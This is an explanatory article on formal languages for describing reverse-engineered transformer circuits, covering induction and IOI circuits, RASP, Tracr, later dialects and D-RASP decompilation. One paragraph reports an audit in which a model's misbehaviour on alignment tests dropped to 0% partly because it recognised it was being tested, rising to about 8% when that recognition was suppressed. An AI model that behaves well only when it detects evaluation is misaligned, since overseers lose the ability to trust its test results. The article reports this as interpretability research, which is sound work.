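# Intermediate representation languages for describing reverse-engineered neural circuits

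## Why descriptions of neural circuits might need a common language

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers work out what some of a network's parts do and usually publish their findings as a mixture of prose, diagrams, code and algebra. Some have proposed using a formal language instead, with a grammar, a definite meaning for every expression, and software to translate between the language and the network's weights. Software engineers call a language used to translate between two others an intermediate representation, or IR. The candidates for neural networks range from small programming languages to causal diagrams and probabilistic models, and most of them describe the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models.

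### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test subject. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Without its indices, the layer that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field is

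$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. At position $t$, a head adds

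$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

to the stream, where $x_s$ is the stream at position $s$ and $A_{t,s}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $s$. The head computes these shares by comparing a query, made from $x_t$, with a key made from each $x_s$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that the choice of position is separate from the choice of content. The query and key matrices settle which position the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies from there and along which direction it writes the copy.

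The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron in an MLP layer reads one direction of the stream and, if the reading is strong enough, writes another. Layer normalisation rescales the vector before a layer reads it. Most accounts leave it out because one can fold nearly all of it into the neighbouring weights, except for the scaling factor, which changes with the input.

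### Features, circuits and interventions

A network's activations are unlabelled numbers, so researchers look for features, directions or other structures in them that represent a concept a person can name, such as "this token is a name". Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

Networks seem to represent far more features than their vectors have dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have written to the stream for every dimension. According to the superposition hypothesis, training places features along directions that are only nearly at right angles, so they overlap and interfere slightly. The usual evidence is that some neurons respond to several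 unrelated things, but this can happen for other reasons, so the hypothesis remains unproven.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that researchers think produces some behaviour, but they use the word for different things. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), the nodes are attention heads and the circuit accounts for a whole task. Other researchers use features as nodes and trace the answer to a single prompt. Two diagrams labelled "circuit" may therefore represent quite different kinds of claims.

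Testing such a claim means interfering with the network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's activation with a constant, either zero or an average over some reference inputs. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the average value, so they used averages. An interchange intervention replaces an activation on one input with its value on another. For example, one head's output on a sentence about Mary can be inserted into a run on a sentence about Anna. If the model then answers "Mary", that head carried the name.

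### What an intermediate representation does

Compilers usually turn source code into machine instructions in several steps. The C compiler Clang first translates a program into LLVM IR, an intermediate language of simple operations on named values. Later stages optimise the IR and then lower it, which means rewriting it into more detailed operations, until it consists of instructions for a particular processor. The IR has a defined syntax, so software can reject a malformed file, and a defined meaning, so independent readers can settle whether a rewrite preserved the program's behaviour. A shared IR also reduces the number of translators needed to connect ten source languages to ten processors from a hundred to twenty.

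Decompilers work in the opposite direction from compilers. Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, translates machine code into an intermediate representation called p-code, identifies variables and loops, and produces something resembling C. Magin, who has worked on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, argues that much of modern reverse engineering is feasible only because tools developed over decades handle the parts that people know how to automate. The three main tools (IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja) all run roughly the same pipeline, while interpretability has no pipeline that is as well established.

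In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Chris Olah compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. He matches the network's parameters to the binary, its architecture to the processor, its activations to memory, and its neurons or feature directions to variables. A line such as `y = x + 5` is meaningless until you know what `x` and `y` hold, and Olah concludes that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes talking with Itay Yona, a professional reverse engineer, and finding the mindset "pretty analogous".

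The analogy between decompiling software and reverse-engineering a neural network is weak in ways that matter for language design. A decompiler can recover something like a source program because someone wrote one. Gradient descent produced GPT-2's weights by adjusting them to improve its predictions, so there is no guarantee that a short program can describe what they compute.

Computer memory is also tidier than the residual stream. A byte usually holds one thing at one address, whereas the stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Ordinary programs run one or a few threads, with exact values and discrete branches. Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* describes networks as smoother, often consisting of many components that compute approximate values in parallel.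 One of the best-known circuit descriptions in the field preserves 87% of the behaviour it describes, a level of accuracy that would make a compiler useless.

### Two circuits in plain words

That description concerns indirect objects, and a simpler circuit should come before it. Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B somewhere, and has now reached A again. The circuit raises the probability that B comes next. In a novel about a family called Dursley, a name that splits into several tokens, it helps the model finish the name once the opening token has appeared. It works like this:

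1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a mark into B's residual stream: "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer makes a query from the current token, A, and compares it with keys made from those marks. The position that matches is B's.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, B, towards the output, and B's logit goes up.

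One layer would not be enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A share no information at the start, so something has to bring A's identity to B's position before the two can match. Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where the statistics of English don't help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. When a token has no earlier copy, the head attends to the start of the text and does nothing.

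The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit fills in the name at the end of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's output back to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the core of the circuit, duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name-mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

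The remaining classes are negative name movers, which reduce the model's preference for the right answer, and backup name movers, which copy names mainly after an experimenter has ablated the regular name movers. The backups compensate so well that ablating all the regular ones lowered the model's margin between the two names by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the 26 heads in it preserved 87% of that margin.

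### What the prose leaves out

Anyone who tries to build the circuits from these two accounts quickly runs into trouble, although both sound finished. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) had already complained, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, that much of the existing work on locating behaviours in networks was qualitative and ad hoc, with no agreed way to evaluate its claims. Rousell, whose language TLang describes single heads and neurons, divides the trouble into three parts: a lack of precision, of completeness, and of a tool for thought.

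The first reason is precision, because gaps in existing descriptions are easy to find. The name-mover heads attend to names, but the IOI experiments could not have shown how a head recognises a name. Wang and colleagues computed their ablation averages over sentences of the same template with three random names, so the averages erase which name a head is handling but preserve the fact that it is a name. A smaller problem is explaining why the duplicate-token heads, which attend to tokens identical to the current one, don't simply attend to the current token itself. Rousell noticed this problem when writing the circuit out in full.

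Even the word "copies" has no fixed meaning when applied to an attention head. Elhage and colleagues count a head as copying when the matrix that maps tokens to logits through its value and output weights has mostly positive eigenvalues, though they concede that such a matrix can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it reads. Wang and colleagues measure how often the input name is among the top five output logits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tests whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. A head could pass one of these tests and fail another, but the published description, "this head copies", would be the same whichever test was used.

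A description can be exact about every head it mentions and still omit half the heads involved. The standard explanation of induction is incomplete in this way. *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022) strictly tested a version of it by randomising every activation the explanation treats as irrelevant. According to Rousell, the explanation accounted for only 35% of the improvement in prediction that the induction heads bring on highly repetitive text. To do better, the researchers had to let the previous-token head attend to the last three tokens and add two heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token.

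In larger models, the term "induction circuit" covers at least two mechanisms. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning, alongside the ones that copy token by token. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim.

"Interpretability in the Wild" lists several gaps in the IOI circuit. The researchers did not intervene on the MLP layers, though knocking out all of those after the first stops the model from doing the task. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to see whether the two still behaved similarly. The circuit and model did behave similarly when random sets of heads were removed. But when a greedy search chose the sets to make them differ, their average margins differed by as much as 3.09 logits, compared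 with the intact model's average margin of 3.56.

A formal language would have made the shortfall easier to measure, because software could have checked the description against the network, but it would not have found the missing heads. Rousell suspects that strict tests are rare because they take so much work and because researchers have little incentive to undermine their own explanations. A formal language helps with the work but doesn't address the incentive.

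Rousell's remaining complaint is that programmers reason about large systems with abstractions they have used for years, but nobody has comparable ones for a computation made of many small approximate contributions. This diagnosis seems right, but it is the least tested of the three, and Rousell reports no experiment on whether a notation helps anyone reason better. A deeper worry is that people designed the abstractions of programming for their own use, while those of a network have to come from whatever training produced. Barez and colleagues note recent doubts that ordinary language can faithfully describe everything training produces.

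An explanation of "how GPT-2 small does IOI" also needs to state which sentences, which score and which interventions it covers. Wang and colleagues count a success whenever the model ranks "Mary" above "John", and by that count GPT-2 small succeeds 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as its test case, scores the single-token answer and gets 79.7%. The inputs matter as much as the scoring. When the prompt includes an added sentence that repeats the other name ("Mary had a good day"), the model prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. The S-inhibition heads then attend to the second "Mary" too, which the original analysis did not cover. A well-designed format could require authors to specify this scope, which they can leave out in prose.

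### Whether full descriptions are worth pursuing

All this assumes that detailed descriptions of mechanisms are worth having, which some of the field's leading researchers now doubt. In September 2025 the interviewer Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why the team had changed course. They wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, and their reasons bear directly on any IR. Superposition, especially across layers, hides the variables. Methods that split activations into features leave an approximation error that shows no sign of going away. Self-repair, as in the backup name movers, makes the results of interventions harder to interpret.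 Modern models also sample long chains of text and call tools, so the algorithm no longer fits inside one pass through the network.

Their alternative is to pick a concrete task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it works. Their main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, in part because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and the researchers didn't need a circuit diagram to find it, let alone a program.

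Gao (2025) replied for the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, compares partial methods to debugging with print statements. Each one gives a few bits of information, and together they may mislead, whereas a debugger exposes wrong assumptions all at once. Gao also argues that knowing why a safety method works gives some warning before it fails on models unlike today's.

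As evidence of feasibility, Gao points to circuits of half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours about as complex as IOI, whose own circuit has over two dozen whole heads of 64 channels each. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models with sparse weights to get circuits that clean. He also says that every existing technique still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding. He takes this as a sign of room to improve, though a sceptic could conclude from it that such understanding is not feasible.

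One reader replied in the comments that no human can keep all the detail of such a system in mind, and that even a narrow answer needs an argument that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network overturns it. The debate has continued since, and the 2026 post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the pragmatic worldview "quietly broken".

A common language matters, though less than the rhetoric suggests. If Nanda and colleagues are right, nobody will decompile a frontier model soon, and a language built only for that purpose would go unused. But they accept predictions about the effect of an intervention as a good test of understanding, and a formal description makes such predictions easier to generate, even when it covers only one behaviour on one kind of input. They also mention that agents can now carry out some of these investigations, which makes findings more useful in a form that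 a machine can check.

It therefore makes sense to judge each language by how well it handles partial descriptions as well as complete ones. Four questions cover most of the differences between the languages, and the induction circuit provides a concrete example for each question.

1. What can the language express? It might manage only the ideal previous-token head, or also the real one, which spreads some attention over the last three tokens.
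2. How does anyone obtain a description from a trained network: by hand, by automated search, or by training a second model to imitate the first?
3. How does anyone check the description, on which inputs and under which interventions, and does the check end in a score or a proof?
4. How do two descriptions combine? Induction heads turn up inside the IOI circuit, where their output tells the S-inhibition heads the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next token. A description of the induction circuit that records only "copies B" would not fit there.

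## RASP: programs whose operations mirror a transformer

RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) because transformers had no abstract model comparable to the finite automata already used to describe recurrent networks. A RASP program describes an algorithm without specifying any weights, so as an intermediate representation it is closer to a human explanation than to the network itself.

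### The language

On an input of length $n$, a RASP program works with sequences of length $n$ and with $n \times n$ tables of true/false values, called selectors. The built-in sequences are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which is 0, 1, 2 and so on. Programs build everything else from three kinds of operation.

- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from the values already there, as in `indices + 1`. They mirror the MLP layers.
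- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as `==`. For each query position, it marks the key positions that pass the comparison. It mirrors a head's attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes a selector and a sequence of values, and at each position averages the values that the selector marked. It mirrors what the head then copies.

RASP separates `select` from `aggregate`, the same distinction Elhage and colleagues drew between where an attention head reads and what it moves. It has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

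This program reverses a string:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select(1, 1, ==), 1 if indices == 0 else 0)
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

On the input "hey", the comparison `1 == 1` holds everywhere, so every position averages the sequence [1, 0, 0] and gets 1/3. Inverting that gives `length` = [3, 3, 3]. The elementwise expression `length - indices - 1` is then [2, 1, 0], and `flip` marks, for each position (row), the position (column) at the opposite end:

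$$\text{flip}(\text{hey}) = \begin{bmatrix} F & F & T \\ F & T & F \\ T & F & F \end{bmatrix}$$

The last line copies the marked tokens and produces "yeh". Computing `length` and reversing the tokens each require an attention head, and the reversal depends on `length`. Two layers with one head each should therefore be enough to implement the program.

When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size on the task, the models averaged 99.9% accuracy, compared with 23.1% for one-layer versions. The second-layer head matched `flip`, but the first-layer head did not match the program, because it gave more weight to the last position instead of averaging over all positions. Across eight tasks, the best trained models scored between 96% and 100%, but the attention patterns fully matched the program only for counting how often each token occurs. For sorting, a model with one layer fewer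 did just as well, apparently by counting how often each member of a small alphabet appeared. A RASP program can thus indicate how large a network a task needs without accurately describing the algorithm that training finds.

The induction circuit is about as short:

```
prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens, "-")
match      = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
induction  = aggregate(match, tokens, "-")
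```

In this example, each position can read only itself and earlier positions, as in GPT-2. On "abcda", `prev_token` is [-, a, b, c, d], where the dash is the value a position receives when the selector marks nothing. The final "a" matches position 1, whose previous token is "a", and copies that position's token, "b". The three lines correspond to the three steps of the prose account.

Writing the circuit as code requires a choice that the prose description left open. On "abaca", the final "a" matches two positions, one holding "b" and the other "c", and two letters have no meaningful average. The `induct` function in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) takes the earliest match. It looks up the position of that match and then fetches its token, which takes three attention operations in a row where the circuit has two. The function is therefore a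 wrong description of the mechanism, though it is a reasonable program for the behaviour.

The RASP program cannot represent other properties of the real circuit. A selector can mark the last three tokens, but `aggregate` then weights them equally, while a trained previous-token head can weight them unequally. The program also outputs "b", whereas the head only raises the logit of "b".

### How Tracr turns a program into weights

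The compiler of Weiss and colleagues worked out how many heads and layers a program needs, but not the weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied those. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

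1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length.
3. It translates each node separately. An elementwise function becomes an MLP block, which is a lookup table for categories and a piecewise-linear approximation for numbers. A selector becomes a head's query-key matrix, and the matching `aggregate` becomes its value-output matrix.
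4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after its inputs.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others. A category gets a one-hot code, with one dimension per possible value, and a number gets a single dimension.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes out ordinary weight matrices.

Tracr compiles a program into its own intermediate representation, Craft, before producing the weights. Craft is an assembly-like language of matrices with named dimensions. The compiled example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It has 14 residual dimensions: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`. On "xacx" it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

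Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 so that the weights on unselected positions are close to zero. When a selector selects no positions, the head attends to a token that Tracr requires at the start of every input, much as induction heads in trained transformers do when there is no match.

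Tracr does not support combining RASP selectors with "and" or "or", because a single attention head cannot in general do this. Suppose a head implements "or" by adding the scores of two selectors. A position then scores 2 if it satisfies both and 1 if it satisfies only one. When both kinds of position are present, the sharpened softmax gives almost no weight to those that score 1. Lindner and colleagues proved that no choice of weights solves this problem, except for very restricted selectors.

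A compiled model has a known mechanism, so researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it, and several benchmarks now use this approach. Lindner and colleagues also studied how such models change when gradient descent compresses them. They froze the weights and trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream, penalizing differences from the original layer outputs. The example above went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. With 8 dimensions, the model no longer represented the letters it didn't need and stored positions in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

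Compression worked less well on a sorting program. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to have replaced a one-hot code for each token's destination with a single number. A little training, even with nearly everything held fixed, had produced a network that the source code no longer described exactly.

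### Four dialects

Later researchers changed RASP to suit their own questions. (Two relatives, Transformer Programs and D-RASP, serve to recover programs from trained models.)

Zhou and colleagues studied which algorithms a transformer can learn, and they thought RASP too permissive because it allows any function of a real number at each position. RASP-L, for "learnable", restricts ordinary values to 8-bit integers. Programs may compare positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they may not add or halve positions, since position embeddings learned on inputs of length 20 may not support that arithmetic at length 50. RASP-L also lets `aggregate` take a minimum or maximum as well as an average.

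*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) introduces B-RASP, whose only values are true and false. Instead of averaging, an attention operation selects the leftmost or rightmost position that meets its condition. The two matches in "abaca" therefore cause no trouble, because the program has to specify which one to use.

C-RASP replaces selection with counting. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) builds it around one operation, $\#[j \le i]\,P(j)$, the number of positions up to $i$ where $P$ holds. Programs can add, subtract and compare counts. To check balanced brackets, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, marks a violation wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts if the totals are equal and the violation count is zero. It rejects "())(" because closing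 brackets outnumber opening ones at the third character, even though the totals are equal.

ALTA (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) adds loops and describes the MLP with rules of the form "if these variables have these values, set that variable to this". These rules replace Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of values. One ALTA program has more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of variable values but compiles to an MLP with fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. ALTA programs loop by running the same layer repeatedly. To find whether a string has an odd number of ones, each position waits until its left neighbour has finished, combines the neighbour's answer with its own bit, and marks itself finished. On [1, 0, 1], the answers after two passes are [1, 1, 0], and the final 0 means that the whole string has an even number of ones.

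### What the theorems prove

Most theorems about these dialects concern formal languages, which are sets of strings. A transformer recognises a language if it accepts exactly the strings in the set, at any length.

Yang and colleagues proved that B-RASP programs recognise exactly the same languages as transformers without position embeddings whose heads each attend to a single position and never to their own. The proof translates in both directions, so it includes a way to decompile these transformers into B-RASP, though current models do not use this kind of attention. Both formalisms are also equivalent to linear temporal logic, a logic of statements such as "b has held since the last #". The languages they recognise are the star-free ones, which can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement. For example, repetitions of "ab" form a star-free language, but strings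 of "a" with even length do not. Each extra layer lets these transformers recognise more languages.

C-RASP compiles exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention, for inputs of any length. The construction avoids sharp attention. A head that attends equally to all earlier positions computes the average of $P$, which is the count divided by a number that depends only on the position. Two counts at the same position share that divisor, so an MLP can compare them without undoing the division. The construction also stores every value next to its negative. This keeps the vector's mean at zero, so layer normalisation only rescales the vector.

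C-RASP gives up selective lookup. Yang and Chiang note that it does not seem able to recognise strings containing "aa", which requires knowing the immediately preceding token. If that is right, C-RASP as they defined it cannot express even the first step of the induction circuit, which B-RASP expresses in one line.

The usual upper bound on what transformers can express is first-order logic with majority quantifiers, which can express "for more than half of the positions". The bound applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Majority quantifiers can do all the counting that C-RASP does, and in 2024 Yang and Chiang suspected that the logic was strictly stronger because it can also multiply integers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that every counting property C-RASP can define reduces to linear inequalities and remainders.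 C-RASP is therefore strictly weaker than majority logic, which can also define properties such as "the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's".

A transformer's numerical precision strongly affects which RASP variant matches it. Yang and Chiang showed that C-RASP can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of bits per value and no position embeddings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a sharper result that fixed-precision transformers are exactly equivalent to C-RASP₊, a fragment of C-RASP that allows only positive coefficients. C-RASP₊ has the same power as a temporal logic with one operator for the past, so it cannot compare two counts that grow without limit.

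These results do not show what a trained model does. A proof that a language is expressible shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. For example, softmax transformers that compute parity exist, but Yang and colleagues point out that transformers do not learn parity in practice. Trained models can also come close to computing languages that C-RASP cannot express. *The Counting Power of Transformers* reports training softmax classifiers on the squared condition above and on higher powers, all outside C-RASP. They reached 99% accuracy on test strings and 94% to 97% on a separate generalisation set, though this does not prove that they compute powers exactly. The theorems also concern accepting and rejecting strings, while a language model assigns probabilities to next tokens.

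### The length generalisation conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a link between short programs and training. According to their RASP-Generalization Conjecture, a transformer trained on an algorithmic task is likely to handle inputs longer than any it trained on if three conditions hold:

1. One transformer, with one setting of its weights, can compute the correct next token at every length.
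2. Someone can write that computation as a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

Of the seven tasks tested, four had short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, sorting, and copying a string without repeated tokens. Models generalised well to longer inputs on all of these. For example, models trained to count sequences of up to 60 numbers were near perfect at 150. The other three tasks, addition, parity and copying strings with repeated tokens, had no simple program, and models failed to generalise on them. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once inputs were five tokens longer than in training.

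In the copying task where every token is unique, an induction head can always find the current position in the string, and models trained on lengths up to 40 copied strings of length 50 perfectly. In the task with only two symbols, the current token has many earlier copies, so an induction head doesn't work, and models failed to copy longer strings.

The researchers' interventions are more convincing than sorting tasks into two groups after the fact, which would be weak evidence because they wrote the programs themselves. They redesigned the parity task so that the model writes down a running answer, which makes each step a simple RASP-L program. Every model trained on lengths up to 40 then solved length 50. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order, with markers for each digit's place, had a similar effect on addition. For finding the most frequent token, they added written steps that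 look natural to a person but need a longer RASP-L program, and performance fell. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extended the idea to tasks that a model can solve by repeating a RASP-L program, and found that transformers with repeated layers generalised better on copying, parity and addition.

The conjecture is still informal and does not predict how far a model will generalise. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so a claim that no simple program exists often means only that nobody has found one.

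Experiments with ALTA give a reason to doubt at least one version of the simplicity idea. Shaw and colleagues compared a step-by-step parity program, which needs 7 MLP rules after pruning, with one that counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd, which needs 31. Transformers trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the 31-rule program. They generalised to somewhat longer strings, but not to strings with more ones than they had seen in training. When Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights and trained the MLP on the intermediate values of the 7-rule program, the model generalised to all the lengths they tested. Ordinary training seemed to favour the algorithm with fewer layers over the one with fewer rules. Rule count is not RASP-L length, so this does not refute the conjecture, but it shows that whether transformers learn the simpler program depends heavily on how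 simplicity is measured.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that trained weights resemble compiled ones. Given random sequences, their counting models nearly always added one to the previous number, as the program would, but sometimes stopped too early. A RASP-L program that correctly predicts generalisation may therefore describe the circuit incorrectly.

### What still separates RASP from current models

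Each dialect removes some of the simplifications in RASP and Tracr, and none removes them all.

| Simplification | Trained language models | Dialects that relax it |
|---|---|---|
| A head gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest | Softmax gives every position some weight, in unequal shares | C-RASP fits softmax exactly, but uses only equal weights |
| Variables are one-hot codes or single numbers | Features may be directions that match no single dimension | None |
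| Variables never overlap | Features probably share dimensions (superposition) | None |
| Positions are absolute numbers, open to any arithmetic | Many models encode relative distance | ALTA offers relative positions; RASP-L limits the arithmetic; B-RASP and C-RASP can work from order alone |
| No layer normalisation | Nearly all models normalise | C-RASP; B-RASP in an extended form |
| One definite output | A probability for every token | C-RASP in part: an extension spreads probability equally over the permitted tokens |

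The two rows without a remedy matter most for describing a real network. Tracr's encoding of the current token alone would take about 50,000 dimensions with GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions for all its variables. A trained model must store its variables some other way, and RASP has no syntax for recording how. A RASP description of a trained model therefore also needs an alignment map that links each variable in the program to a part of the network.

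## Recovering programs from trained models

Tracr turns a RASP program into weights, but a trained network has no labelled variables to work backwards from. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the network into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect that stays close to what a transformer computes. The translation is exact for every GPT-2-style transformer, given one assumption about layer normalisation. The researchers then delete as much of the program as they can while its outputs still agree with the network's. Each variable comes from a known path through the network, so the translation also supplies the alignment map that RASP lacks.

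### The operations of D-RASP

A D-RASP variable holds a vector at each position. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, and builds the rest with four operations. The `token` variable has one dimension per vocabulary entry and marks the current token with a 1. The `pos` variable marks the current position in the same way.

- `select` scores every pair of positions. Given a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$, position $i$ gives position $s$ the score $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$. A simpler form ignores the query and uses a row vector, $\alpha(i,s) = b\, v_k(s)$.
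- `aggregate` adds up any number of selectors, turns the totals into attention weights with softmax, and averages a variable $w$ using those weights:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s), \qquad a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,s)\right)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\left(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,s')\right)}$$

- `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, $v(i) = f(v_1(i), \ldots, v_m(i))$, as an MLP layer does.
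- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token, $p(i) = A\, v(i)$, or contributes a constant vector. The program adds up all these scores and applies softmax, or a sigmoid when several next tokens are acceptable.

Selectors here hold numbers instead of true/false values, so they can easily represent a previous-token head that spreads unequal attention over the last three tokens.

Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP, the counting dialect. The restricted programs may not use `pos`. Every number in their `select` and `project` operations must be the logarithm of a positive rational, or minus infinity, and they round the results of `aggregate` and `element_wise_op` down to a fixed number of bits. Softmax exponentiates these logarithms, so the attention weights are rational, and C-RASP can determine the rounded value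 of an average by comparing weighted counts. In the other direction, a D-RASP program can test the C-RASP condition "at least as many a's as b's" by averaging +1 for every "a" and −1 for every "b" and checking the sign. Rounding down keeps a tiny negative average negative.

### An exact translation, and its size

In the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices for tokens and positions. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ scores two positions by

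$$\big(E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)\big)^\top Q^\top K\, \big(E\,\text{token}(s) + P\,\text{pos}(s)\big).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` line. The token-to-token term has the matrix $A = E^\top Q^\top K E$, a table of how strongly each word in the vocabulary attends to each other word. The product sums over the dimensions of the residual stream, so nobody needs to interpret them. Two `aggregate` lines represent the head's weighted mix of tokens and its weighted mix of positions, and an `element_wise_op` line represents the MLP.

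Later layers repeat the procedure on a longer list of variables. At every layer, the stream remains a sum of the variables so far, each multiplied by a matrix that software can calculate from the weights:

$$y_i = \sum_k C_k\, v_k(i).$$

The matrices $C_k$ are the alignment map. MLP outputs are less convenient than the rest because they stay in the network's own unlabelled dimensions until a later step produces a better description.

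Splitting the stream into a sum in this way works only if layer normalisation doesn't mix the terms. Normalisation divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on everything in it. The linear layer-norm assumption is that a constant can replace this division with negligible effect on the model's outputs:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

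The theorem requires the two sides to be equal, but in the experiments Huang and colleagues fit $\gamma'$ by training, so the two sides are only approximately equal. To support this approximation, they cite work by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to work without the division with little loss in performance. A program for the fine-tuned model would still describe a slightly different network from the original.

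The size of the program is a bigger problem. Information can pass through any head or around it, so each head makes a new variable from each earlier variable. If the translation also gives each MLP a separate function for each of its inputs, a layer with $H$ heads multiplies the number of variables by $2(H+1)$. With four heads per layer, two variables become 20, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The number of `select` lines grows faster, because each head needs one for every pair of variables. In the fourth layer, 2,000 variables make four million pairs for each of the four heads, and the whole program has 16,201,616 lines. By the same formula, GPT-2 small would need more than $10^{32}$ lines.

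### Pruning and primitives

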